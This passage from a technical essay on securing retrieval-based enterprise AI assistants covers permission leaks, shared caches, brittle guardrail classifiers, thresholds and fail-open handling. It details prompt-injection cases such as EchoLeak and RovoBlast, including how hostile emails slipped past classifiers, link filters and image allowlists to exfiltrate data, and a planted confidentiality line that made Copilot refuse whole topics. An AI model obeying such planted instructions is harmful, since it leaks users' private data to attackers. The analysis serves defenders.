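Monday's answer mentions the discount. Wednesday's answer cites only the renewal clause, although Norden's mail is still in her inbox and her permissions have not changed. She can infer that passages she may not read have displaced the mail from the search results. If she knows that the assistant always fetches five passages, she can count the hidden ones. Without reading the secret papers, she has learned that someone is writing about the renewal, and she has also received a worse answer.

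Let D be the passages she may read and H the ones she may not. Filtering afterwards and restricting beforehand produce different sets of passages:

filtered afterwards: top₅(D ∪ H) ∩ D

restricted beforehand: top₅(D)

Adding a document to H can change the first set, but it cannot change the second if each passage's score depends only on the passage and the question. Under that condition, the second set meets the requirement behind noninterference, that secret inputs do not change public outputs.

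Fetching more candidates reduces the problem. If a user may read a fraction f of the passages close to her question, the orchestrator must fetch about 5/f passages to get five she may read, or 25 when f is 0.2 and 500 when f is 0.01. An orchestrator that keeps fetching until it has five permitted passages gets the same result as a search restricted to permitted passages, though the longer wait might reveal that the filter removed many passages.

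Restricted search can also leak information more subtly, through the order of its results. Many systems combine vectors with keyword scores, which give more weight to rare words. If forty secret papers mention Norden, the word becomes less rare, which may change the order of the permitted passages. Liu does not claim that the design prevents this, which would require separate word statistics for each audience.

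An assistant can leak information before it searches. If it asks an employee which of several similarly named projects she means, the list may include one that she should not know about. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore advises checking permissions before the assistant lists the names.

### When permissions change

If the index stores its own copy of the permissions, that copy can go out of date. Suppose the employee moves from purchasing to marketing at nine in the morning, and the company withdraws her access to supplier contracts. If the index updates its permissions at midnight, the assistant can use those contracts to answer her questions for another 15 hours, even though she can no longer open the files. If the index updates every T hours, a change made at a random time takes T/2 hours on average to reach it.

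RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, demonstrated a similar delay in Copilot for Microsoft 365, using documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. After they deleted a genuine document, Copilot continued to answer from it for about 164 seconds. When they removed only the sensitive text, the delay was about 183 seconds. Copilot could also cite a planted document after its author had deleted it, leaving the reader with a dead link and no easy way to investigate.

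The researchers pointed out that the same delay could expose a file that someone shared by mistake and quickly made private again. However, they measured how long deletions took to reach the index, and withdrawn permissions may take a different amount of time. They attributed the delay to a trade-off between speed and security, since updating the index continuously uses more computing power.

Checking permissions when the employee asks a question avoids relying on an outdated copy of them. Pinecone's *RAG with Access Control* demonstrates this with a user who can read two documents. The developer withdraws access to one and repeats the question, and the information should no longer be available. Filtering after retrieval therefore has an advantage over restricting the search by stored metadata. An integrator can combine the two by narrowing the search with metadata and then checking the few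 remaining passages against current permissions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses this combination in its main example, with separate storage for restricted documents.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, attribute stale data and leaks between customers to the use of separate systems for vectors, permissions and cached results. They propose keeping vectors and permissions in one database, which can update them together. In their tests on 50,000 documents, this left no period of inconsistency and cut the delay for searches within one customer's data by 74%. A company whose files remain in SharePoint or a mail system would still have to copy permissions from there.

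Text retrieved from the index needs its own access rules. An assistant's summary of two documents, for example, may contain secrets from both, so Liu restricts it to people who may read both documents.

### Answers from someone else's cache

A cache stores earlier results to save time and money. A semantic cache stores each question's vector with its answer, and returns that answer when a new question is close enough in meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, write the test as

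sim(q₁, q₂) ≥ τ

where q₁ and q₂ are the vectors of the two questions and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. They say that providers such as AWS and Microsoft use semantic caches, often shared between customers.

Suppose a director asks about the company's plans for Norden, and the assistant answers from the board paper and stores the answer. The purchasing employee then asks a similar question. If the two questions have a similarity score of 0.96 and the threshold for reusing an answer is 0.95, the assistant gives her the director's answer without running the retriever, so the retriever never checks her permissions.

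A semantic cache can also return an answer to the wrong question, which *MemBoost* (2026) calls a false hit. Raising the threshold reduces false hits but saves less computation. Zhang and colleagues argue that this conflict is inherent, because a cache that groups similar questions must sometimes group questions that need different answers. A higher threshold does not enforce permissions, since the director and the employee could ask identical questions and be entitled to different answers.

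Giving each user a separate cache fixes the permission problem, but it loses most of the benefit of caching when many people each ask the same question once. An integrator could instead store a list of the source documents with each cached answer and reuse the answer only for people who may read all of them. The system would have to check current permissions on every cache hit, but this takes much less computation than running a language model.

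Model providers also cache their intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt. A faster reply can then reveal that someone recently sent the same opening text, though not the answer they received. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) concludes that only per-user caching prevents this completely. According to the paper, this would probably lose little of the benefit of caching, because different users seldom send prompts with long identical openings. Where a provider shares a cache across an organisation, the paper suggests that a company could register separate organisations for different groups of staff.

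### A rule enforced in some folders but not others

In January 2026, Microsoft identified a fault in Copilot Chat, logged as CW1226324. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, the assistant summarised emails labelled confidential despite policies meant to prevent it from doing so. The fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders but not the inbox. In a notice quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot was processing labelled messages "incorrectly". TechInformed reports that Microsoft blamed "a code issue", and that public copies of the notice do not give the number of customers or emails affected.

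A Microsoft spokesperson told the technology site CyberGuy (in an article carried by WFMD) that the emails were the user's own drafts and sent messages, and that nobody gained access to new information. This makes the incident less serious than a leak between colleagues. But a sent reply often quotes the message it answers, so Copilot may also have processed other people's confidential text. The companies had also set a rule about what the assistant could process, separate from what the employee could open. They did so with controls that, as ITPro explains, Microsoft had built to let companies keep AI away from sensitive material. The employee's right to read her own mail did not make it acceptable for Copilot to break that rule.

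In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. A sentence in an ordinary document claiming that its contents were confidential could make Copilot refuse to answer questions about the whole subject, even when other documents held the answers. They attributed this to Copilot's content filter. Any employee able to share a file could therefore stop Copilot from answering colleagues' questions about a topic. Access rules should be kept in records that document authors cannot forge, and the system has to apply them however it reaches the text.

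Liu's guarantee that no forbidden item enters the prompt holds only if every path from memory to the model, including direct lookups and retries, goes through the same check. The number of paths grows as integrators add features. Some retrievers also follow links between related records. If permissions were checked only for the starting record, the search could move from a permitted supplier file to a forbidden legal one. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permissions at each step.

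### RovoBlast and the victim's own rights

Even if every route applies the rules correctly, an attacker may be able to use the permissions of someone who is allowed to read the data. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes such an attack on Rovo, an assistant from Atlassian, which makes the Jira task tracker and the Confluence wiki. A pre-filled link placed an outsider's instructions in the victim's chat, as in Reprompt. Rovo then searched company data with the victim's permissions, so the attack did not need to bypass any, and sent the results outside the company.

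The Hacker News reports that the attack could extract a private API key (a password that one program uses to access another) from Confluence. Restricting the search to documents the victim could read would not have protected the key, because the victim was allowed to read it. The permission check covers only whether the employee may read the document, not whether she wanted it or where the text will go next.

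The possible damage was large because Rovo could search Atlassian's products and connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365, and its connectors covered more than 50 platforms. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, adds that customers cannot fully remove Rovo.

According to Bugcrowd's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)* (2026), a researcher reported the fault on 4 November 2025 and Atlassian deployed a fix about eight months later, on 8 July 2026. Varonis published its account in August. The fix blocked the attack through the link, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it affects a separate finding involving Rovo's web-search setting. Atlassian told SecurityWeek that an attack works only if a user gives Rovo untrusted content, and compared the problem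 to phishing. Customers can train staff to be careful with links, but someone will eventually click a malicious one.

### Giving the assistant less access than its user

Varonis recommends limiting which systems Rovo can access, disconnecting unused services and blocking its access to legal, human resources, finance and incident-response files. Varonis sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound. If an employee can open 40,000 files and her work with the assistant involves 2,000, restricting the assistant to those 2,000 removes 95% of the files that a successful attack could reach. This doesn't make an attack less likely to succeed, and the remaining files may include the ones the attacker wants.

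Many employees can open far more files than they need. RoyChowdhury and colleagues note that misconfigured access is very common in large companies. If someone leaves a salary file open to the whole company, an assistant that searches everything an employee can open may find it in seconds, even if she might never have found it herself. This can happen whether she or an attacker writes the question.

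*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate that checks a person's role and a relationship before the model receives a document. In the staff assistant, the role might be purchasing and the relationship might be responsibility for a particular supplier. A purchasing employee responsible for Norden could then use the assistant on Norden's contract, but not on contracts with suppliers they aren't responsible for. The gate is ordinary software that does not take the request as input, so hostile instructions in the chat window cannot change its decision.

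These limits also block legitimate work. Excluding finance files stops the assistant from comparing Norden's invoices with its contract and from helping finance staff with much of their own work. Liu gives a similar example. Keeping each conversation's memory separate prevents leaks between conversations, but the assistant then cannot remind Bob in private of something he heard in a group discussion.

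A language model could infer which files each task requires, but this reintroduces uncertain judgments. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites a test of 389 queries in which an AI-based role filter scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken detections, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. In another study, a filter for confidential company material caught only 74.35% of cases when questions did not name the project. A filter that misses this many cases may be useful as an extra warning, but it is too weak to replace a permission rule.

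One compromise is to start with narrow access and let the employee add a particular folder for one conversation. Liu applies a similar principle to memories, letting more people see an item only when someone explicitly authorises it for that item. For this compromise to help against an attack like RovoBlast, the employee must grant access through a control outside the chat, because otherwise a pre-filled message could make the request for her. Systems that track where data came from could also wait until outside text enters the prompt before reducing access.

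Each extra step in adding a folder to the assistant's search takes time, and employees may avoid it by pasting a restricted document into the chat window. The assistant then receives the text without the file's access rules, and the retriever's checks no longer apply. Integrators therefore have to make adding a folder reasonably easy, or the limits on search will lead employees to put the most sensitive text into the chat window, the part of the system with the fewest controls.

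## How classifiers lose accuracy and force when placed in a larger system

A classifier's builder tests it on a collection of texts and reports how many it labels correctly. The integrator then chooses which text to send it, how to interpret its output and what to do with the label. Poor choices can make an accurate classifier unreliable or leave its labels with no effect. Users can also change the classifier's task. When an employee pastes a restricted document into the staff assistant's chat window, the input classifier has to label several pages instead of a one-line question.

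### Harmless documents that change the verdict

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how a classifier's verdicts change when someone adds harmless documents to the text it labels. Let g(x) be the label for question x, and let x′ be the same question with retrieved documents added. A flip is a case in which g(x) and g(x′) differ, and

flip rate = number of flips / number of cases

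When the classifier labels answers, it reads the question x and the answer y together. A flip then means that g(x, y) and g(x′, y) differ even though the answer is the same.

Computing a flip rate does not require correct labels, but the rate does not measure accuracy. A classifier that allowed everything would have a flip rate of zero. She et al. therefore also counted regressions, the flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

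Researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, general language models that they instructed to do the same job. For each of 6,795 harmful questions from seven public collections, a keyword-based retriever fetched five passages from the English Wikipedia. Eight language models then wrote 54,179 answers in total. The researchers also ran the test on 1,569 harmless questions from two collections designed to measure how often language models refuse such requests.

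| | Labelling questions | Labelling answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate, harmful questions | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five classifiers | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Share of those flips that were regressions | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |
| Share that were regressions, harmless questions | 33% | 62% of 50 flips checked by hand |

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on harmful questions, at 24%. Out of every 100 harmful questions, it allowed about 22 with documents that it had blocked without them, and blocked about two that it had allowed. Yet it was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards at labelling answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second steadiest of all five classifiers on questions and the least steady on answers. An integrator therefore cannot assume that a classifier that is steady on questions will also be steady on answers, or vice versa.

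A single document produced most of the flips, so the length of the added text was not the main cause. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the flip rate on answers was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. However, extra documents made some classifiers err more often in the dangerous direction. For Llama Guard 4, regressions rose from 55% of flips on questions with one document to 95% with ten. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones, or using a different retriever, changed the flip rates somewhat, but many flips remained.

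The results for harmless questions suggest why this happens. About 14% of verdicts on those questions flipped, mostly from a wrong "not allowed" to a correct "allowed". Wikipedia text seems to push the classifiers towards "allowed" whatever the question. She and colleagues suggest that the classifiers associate informational text with safety, or default to "allowed" when a text is complicated. An integrator who tested the assistant only with harmless questions would see fewer false alarms and might conclude the classifier had improved.

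Two remedies helped little. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason longer before answering cut its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. Instructing the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips on answers for all five classifiers and on questions for three, but for four of the five it raised the share of question flips that were regressions.

The experiment counts every change of verdict as a fault, which is reasonable for questions chosen because they are plainly harmful, but a document might rightly change the verdict on an ambiguous question. The experiment also used only one document collection and tested for harmful content, so its figures do not show how well classifiers detect planted instructions in company mail.

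An integrator can avoid these flips by sending the input classifier the question without the passages, which is closer to what its builder tested. But then the classifier does not check the passages.

### Retrieved text that no classifier checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has this arrangement in Bedrock, its service for building applications on language models. One Bedrock operation searches a company's documents and writes an answer in a single call. According to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, guardrails apply only to the input and the generated response, not to the references retrieved from the document store. If the staff assistant used this operation, an instruction in Norden's mail would reach the dialogue model without passing through a classifier, even with the integrator's guardrails turned on.

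Integrators who build the prompt themselves have more choice over what the guardrails check. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains that the orchestrator can put tags around the text to be checked, and the guardrails ignore everything else. AWS suggests that an integrator may need to check only the user's question if the search results come from trusted documentation, and only the current message if earlier turns have already been through the guardrails. Checking less text is faster and cheaper. This advice suits manuals that only the company can edit, but the staff assistant's search results include mail from outsiders.

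If a prompt contains none of the tags, most Bedrock filters check all of it. But in the operations that rely on these tags, the prompt attack filter checks nothing without them, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS also defines a prompt attack as a kind of user prompt. An integrator could tag Norden's mail as well, but would then be using the filter on text outside that definition and would have to test whether it works there.

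Guardrail coverage can also differ between services from the same vendor. AWS's *Configure and customize queries for managed knowledge bases* describes filters that block harmful content in model inputs and responses, so it is unclear whether a retrieved passage counts as an input. Bedrock's newer agentic retrieval has a separate guardrail setting, described in AWS's *AgenticRetrieveBedrockGuardrailConfiguration*. An integrator who switches between these services needs to recheck what the guardrails cover.

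Microsoft's Prompt Shields service can check documents for planted instructions, a form of indirect attack. According to Microsoft's guide for the older version of its Foundry platform, the safety system by default checks the latest user message for four kinds of harmful content. For it to check documents for indirect attacks, the integrator must turn that option on and the orchestrator must mark where the document text begins and ends. The orchestrator should also escape special characters (replace them with codes) so that the safety system can read the text correctly.

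A similar condition applies when integrators call Prompt Shields through other software. *Azure Prompt Shields*, part of the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, notes that the service analyses documents only if the calling program passes them to it. The document check can therefore be on in the settings while the orchestrator sends it no documents. Integrators can find this fault by logging how many passages go to the classifier and how many go into the prompt, since the first count will be zero even when the second is not.

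Checking every passage for planted instructions still does not protect against planted false information. Microsoft sells a separate groundedness detection tool, which can detect facts the model invents by checking whether its answer is supported by the source materials. The tool cannot detect false information in the sources themselves. If Norden's mail gives the wrong date and the model repeats it, the answer passes because it matches the mail.

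### Text longer than the classifier can read

Even if an integrator sends the passages to a classifier, they may exceed its input limit. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists Prompt Shields' limits as 10,000 characters for the prompt and a combined 10,000 for up to five documents. That page dates from about 2024, but TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway that passes requests to AI services, still stated a 10,000-character limit in August 2026. Five passages of 2,500 characters total 12,500, so the staff assistant would need at least two calls to check the passages for one question.

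Other classifiers read much less. According to *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for hostile prompts, has a window of 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. GPT-5.1 can read 400,000 tokens, nearly 800 times as many. A classifier with a shorter window than the dialogue model can miss something that the model understands from the whole prompt.

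The usual answer is to split the text and label each piece separately, but this raises the number of false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of ten harmless pieces is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A classifier's builder may truthfully report a false alarm rate of 1%, but an integrator who blocks the whole answer whenever one piece is flagged would then refuse almost one harmless request in ten.

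Safeguards can also interfere with each other. One form of Microsoft's spotlighting encodes documents in base-64 so that the dialogue model treats them with less trust. Base-64 represents every three bytes of text with four characters, so a 9,000-character document in plain English becomes 12,000 characters long. Microsoft warns that this can push large documents over the input size limit.

### Messages and answers judged alone

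Even a short text may not contain enough information for a correct label. Suppose an employee asks an assistant whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and it answers, "Yes, that is safe." The answer is harmless if the products are washing-up liquid and water, and dangerous if they are bleach and a cleaner containing ammonia. An output classifier that reads only the answer has to give it the same label in both cases.

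Whether a message in a conversation is harmful can also depend on the messages before it. A person who types "Now do the same for the other one" may have asked for a summary of one contract and want a second, or may have obtained part of a dangerous procedure and want the rest. A classifier that reads only the latest message cannot distinguish these cases, but the dialogue model can, because the orchestrator gives it the earlier turns.

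Confidentiality depends on still more context. "The board will decide on 14 May" may be a suitable answer for a director but a leak if a purchasing employee receives it. A classifier that sees only the answer cannot distinguish these cases, however much its reading of the sentence improves, because the answer doesn't show who asked or which document supplied the date. The orchestrator would have to send the classifier that information as well, or apply the document's access rules before the search.

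A classifier that reads the question and the answer together can handle the cleaning products example correctly. The output classifiers that She and colleagues tested all worked this way, but adding harmless documents to the question could still change the verdict on an unchanged answer. How often the verdict flipped also depended on which language model had written the answer. With answers from Google's Gemma 7B, for example, two of the Llama Guards had their lowest flip rates and the smaller gpt-oss model had its highest. An integrator who replaces the dialogue model should therefore retest the output classifier, even if the classifier is unchanged.

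Reading whole conversations also costs more. Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 300 tokens each. A classifier that reads each new turn once processes 6,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole conversation at every turn, it processes

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 63,000 tokens

which is more than ten times as much. The integrator could reread the full conversation only when a cheaper check finds something suspicious, but the cheaper check then has to recognise suspicious messages without that context.

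AWS's suggestion to leave conversation history out of the check works only if earlier checks covered everything in that history. In the staff assistant, the history may include an answer that repeats text from an email no classifier checked. Checking only the first request is even weaker, as the Reprompt attack showed when later instructions arrived from the attacker's server. Each verdict applies only to the text the classifier checked, so the orchestrator has to run the classifier again when new text enters the prompt.

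### Reading the verdict

The orchestrator has to find the classifier's label in the output. Many classifiers are language models that write "safe" or "unsafe" as ordinary text. A program can get the label faster by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to those two words as its next token, without waiting for the model to write anything.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, describe misreading a classifier's output in their own experiments. The classifier put two line breaks before its verdict, but their program read the label from the first position, where both labels had almost no probability. The program compared these two tiny probabilities and reported that the classifier blocked nothing, when it blocked almost everything.

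In a made-up example, "safe" has a probability of 0.00002 and "unsafe" 0.00001 at the first position, so a program that picks the larger number reads "safe", even though "unsafe" has a probability of 0.97 at the correct position. The researchers addressed this by adding the probabilities of the two labels and checking that the total was close to one. Here the total at the first position is 0.00003, which shows that the program is reading the wrong place.

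The paper reports this error in a research program, not in a commercial product. But an orchestrator that reads verdicts this way could make the same mistake if its classifier were replaced or an update changed the format of the replies. The assistant would then never block anything, and the integrator would see no error messages. After every update, the integrator could check for the fault by sending a few messages that the classifier should block.

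A classifier's reply may also contain no verdict. When She and colleagues set the smaller gpt-oss model to reason at length, it ran out of tokens before reaching a decision in about 20% of cases. An orchestrator that searches the reply for the word "unsafe" and allows everything else would have let those texts through. A safer orchestrator distinguishes three outcomes (allowed, not allowed and no verdict) and has an explicit rule for the third.

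Sometimes the orchestrator reads the verdict correctly, but the settings prevent it from having any effect. Microsoft lets integrators run Prompt Shields in a mode that blocks attacks or one that only annotates them. The reply has separate fields for detection and filtering, so in annotate mode it can report an attack as detected but not filtered. If the orchestrator checks only the filtering field, the request continues. Bedrock offers a similar choice between blocking and detecting without action.

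Annotating is useful during a trial because it lets the integrator count false alarms before they affect any user. But the trial settings may stay in place after launch, and a reviewer who sees attack reports in the logs could then assume that the classifier stopped the attacks.

Some classifiers change a text instead of rejecting it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that a guardrail can replace a response with a prepared message or mask the sensitive information in it. If an integrator runs such a check separately, the orchestrator has to display the masked version. If it keeps its own copy of the answer and uses the check only to decide whether to continue, it will display the unmasked text. A check on the finished answer also can't undo an action the orchestrator has already taken.

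### A threshold copied from another setting

When a classifier returns a score, the orchestrator must set the threshold above which the score is too high. Integrators often have little information for choosing that threshold besides the vendor's recommendation and test results. Even if those results are accurate, they can be a poor guide to how the classifier will perform in a company where attacks are rare.

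In this invented example, the staff assistant answers 20,000 questions a day and retrieves five passages for each, or 100,000 passages in total. One passage in 10,000 contains planted instructions, so ten a day are hostile. The vendor recommends a threshold of 0.5, at which the classifier caught 95% of 1,000 hostile texts and wrongly flagged 1% of 1,000 harmless ones in the vendor's test. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier catches only 70% of hostile texts but wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless ones.

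| | Vendor's test, threshold 0.5 | Staff assistant, threshold 0.5 | Staff assistant, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless texts | 1,000 | 99,990 | 99,990 |
| Hostile texts caught | 950 | 9.5 | 7 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 10 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 0.9% | 12% |

The last row follows from Bayes' theorem. If r is the share of texts that are hostile (the base rate), c the share of hostile texts caught and a the share of harmless texts flagged, then

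share of alarms that are real = rc / (rc + (1 − r)a)

The classifier is equally good in the first two columns, which differ only in the base rate. In the vendor's test, an alarm almost certainly meant an attack. In the staff assistant, about one alarm in 106 is an attack. If a security analyst spent two minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms would take nearly 34 hours to review.

The higher threshold cuts the review to about two hours but misses 2.5 more attacks a day. The lower threshold produces 950 extra false alarms to catch those 2.5 attacks, or 380 for each one. The lower threshold is worth using if a missed attack does more than 380 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is quite plausible if a false alarm removes one passage from an answer and a missed attack can expose a mailbox, but less plausible if each false alarm stops an employee's work for an hour. The right threshold depends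 on what the orchestrator does after an alarm, which the classifier's vendor cannot know.

The catch and false alarm rates may also change in the new setting. Business mail often contains sentences such as "please ignore my previous message", which a detector trained on chat messages may score as an attempt to override instructions. The integrator needs to measure false alarms on a sample of the company's own mail, because the vendor measured its 1% rate in a different setting.

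A threshold set for one classifier also loses its meaning when the integrator switches to another. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on the same 100 harmless prompts, whose topics matched those of 100 harmful ones. Their false-alarm rates differed by 22 percentage points. Mozilla.ai's library converts the yes-or-no verdict from Prompt Shields into a score of 1 or 0, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to reduce false alarms would change nothing.

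The classifier may change while its settings stay the same. AWS periodically updates the models behind Bedrock's guardrails without any action by the customer, and recommends that customers keep testing them. These updates help against new attacks, but a threshold or strength level that suited the assistant before an update may block too much or too little afterward.

### When no verdict arrives

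The orchestrator also needs a rule for when the classifier returns no verdict, which can happen if the network fails, the service is overloaded, or the text is too long. According to Microsoft's guide to the first version of *Prompt Shields*, text over the character limit produces an error instead of a verdict. An orchestrator that fails open would continue despite that error.

A gateway's default setting determines what happens to a request when a classifier fails, unless someone changes it. The AISIX gateway blocks the request by default if Microsoft's classifier fails or times out, according to *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. The gateway also splits long text into pieces of at most 10,000 characters and checks each in its own call, so length alone does not cause an error. Its time limit applies to each call, not to the whole check. With a three-second limit, a text in four pieces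 could take up to 12 seconds if the calls run one after another. An orchestrator that stops waiting after five seconds would need its own rule for what to do next.

Failing open is less dangerous when failures happen at random. Suppose 0.2% of checks fail, regardless of what the text contains. The staff assistant retrieves ten hostile passages a day, so one would go unchecked about every 50 days. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks already misses one every two days, so these failures add little to the risk. Failing closed would instead withhold about 200 passages a day, almost all of them harmless.

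The author of a document controls its length and format, and so can trigger any classifier error that depends on them. If the orchestrator fails open on such errors, an attacker doesn't have to wait 50 days for one to happen by chance. Orchestrators should therefore distinguish service outages from errors caused by a particular text. An integrator might reasonably let typed questions through during a short outage, but should keep any passage that the classifier cannot process out of the prompt.

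The orchestrator may also handle a classifier's correct block as if it were an outage. If a service reports a blocked text with an error code, an orchestrator written to retry after errors may send the text again, or pass it to a backup model that has no classifier.

### False alarms that deny service

Failing closed and setting low thresholds both prevent employees from getting answers. For example, a purchasing employee who asks for the price of a gas detector may have to name a poisonous gas, and a content filter may block the question because of that word. She can rephrase it if the chat window explains what happened. If the window shows only a general error, she may paste the question into an AI service her employer doesn't control.

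Outsiders can deliberately cause false alarms. Suppose the orchestrator sends the question and all five passages to the classifier as one text, and blocks the request if the label is "not allowed". Anyone who gets one suspicious-looking mail into the results for a subject can then stop the assistant from answering questions on it. The mail only has to trigger the classifier, so it works even if it wouldn't have misled the dialogue model. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' test of Copilot, a false claim of confidentiality similarly blocked answers on a whole subject.

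Labelling each passage separately limits this damage, because the orchestrator can leave out the flagged passage and let the model answer from the other four. But if the classifier wrongly flags the renewal clause of the contract, the model may answer from Norden's mail instead and get the answer wrong. The assistant should tell the employee that it left out a source and give her a link to it. This reveals nothing secret if the retriever has already confirmed that she may read the document.

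Microsoft suggests that integrators troubled by false alarms switch from blocking to annotating, or exempt trusted sources from the document check. An exemption is the narrower measure because the check still applies to everything else, but its safety depends on how well the orchestrator can establish who wrote each passage. A folder that only the legal department can edit is a reasonable candidate for exemption, but the company's whole mail system is not, because it includes Norden's messages even though they are stored on the company's own server.

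## How answers become network requests, files and actions

The output classifier evaluates an answer as text for a person to read, but other software acts on parts of it. If the staff assistant's answer contains an image address, the employee's browser requests that image as soon as the answer appears. If it contains a web link, another service may open the page to prepare a preview. Many assistants can also save files, create calendar events and run programs that the dialogue model writes.

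The model's interface contract guarantees only text. Each consumer, meaning each piece of software that receives this text, has its own assumption about it.

| Consumer | What it does with the model's text | What its designers could easily assume |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Requests every image the answer mentions | An image address only identifies a picture |
| Link preview service | Opens a linked page to get its title and picture | Someone wanted to share that link |
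| File store | Saves a document and processes it in the background | A link in a document does nothing until a person clicks it |
| Calendar | Creates an event and shows it to everyone with access | The user chose what the event says |
| Code sandbox | Runs a program in an isolated environment | The program cannot contact outside servers |

These assumptions can all fail when a planted instruction has influenced the model's output. Suppose a purchasing file records that the company would pay Norden up to 48,000 a year, and a planted instruction makes the model add an image whose address ends in that number. Even if the image doesn't exist, the browser sends the address to a server, which logs the request, and whoever runs the server can read the number in the log.

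An outlet is any effect of the model's output that depends on private data and can be observed by an outsider. The image request is the best-known outlet, and attackers have had to bypass several controls to use it.

### EchoLeak and the four controls it passed

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a chain of faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how a single email from outside a company could make Copilot send out data from an employee's session. The researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though she did have to use Copilot. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which is based on public information, assumes a victim who at least occasionally asks Copilot about her mail or projects.

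Copilot also had to retrieve the email and add it to the prompt. A short email is retrieved only for questions close to its subject, but each chunk of a long email can match a different question. Ravia's team didn't know how Copilot's retriever worked, so they wrote a long email that touched on many common office subjects. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

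Microsoft had put four controls between such an email and an outside server. The first was a classifier for what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), meant to keep planted instructions from reaching the dialogue model. It could work only if those instructions looked different from ordinary mail. The researchers wrote theirs as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI or an assistant. Office mail often contains requests to look something up or keep a matter confidential, so the wording alone does not show who is supposed to carry them out. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce.

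The second control was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, to stop attacks in which the user clicks a link whose address contains private data. Copilot's answers use Markdown, a notation in which ordinary characters mark headings, links and images. The filter looked for links in the usual form, with the address directly after the link's text. Markdown also lets a writer put the address elsewhere in the document. The filter missed links written that way, but the chat window still made them clickable. The filter also missed images whose addresses were elsewhere in the document.

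Let F be the set of texts in which the filter finds an outside address, and R the set of texts that the chat window turns into an outside link or image. The filter is complete only if

R ⊆ F

Adding the missed form to F closes one gap, but others may remain as long as the filter and the chat window interpret Markdown separately. A safer design converts the answer into its final structure once, removes forbidden links and images from that structure, and displays exactly what is left.

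Images made the attack more serious because browsers request them without a click. The third control, Copilot's Content Security Policy, was supposed to prevent this. Such a policy restricts where a website's pages may load images and other material from. Copilot's policy blocked images from unknown servers, and the browser enforced it throughout the attack. But the policy protected the data only if an attacker had to receive it directly from the browser, and the browser could send it to a permitted server that passed it on.

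The fourth control was a list of permitted servers, meant to admit images only from services that Microsoft trusted. The version that Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which cover all subdomains. Such a list works only if no service on a trusted domain will forward data to a stranger. The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, where attackers can have their own sites, but it required the victim to accept an invitation. They then found a service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting product, that fetched outside addresses on request and required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data.

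The last two controls failed because of how they interacted. The browser applied the list correctly, and preview services ordinarily fetch outside pages. Even flawless implementations of the same specifications would not have stopped the leak.

The hostile email also included an instruction to its supposed reader never to mention it, and Copilot left it out of its source references, which might otherwise have led the employee to the email afterwards. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. An orchestrator can prevent such omissions by listing sources from its own record of the passages in the prompt instead of relying on the model to name them.

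Aim's researchers call the central fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This made Copilot a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. The attack could expose anything in the model's prompt, including the conversation so far and documents that Copilot had fetched.

### What Microsoft and the researchers said about EchoLeak

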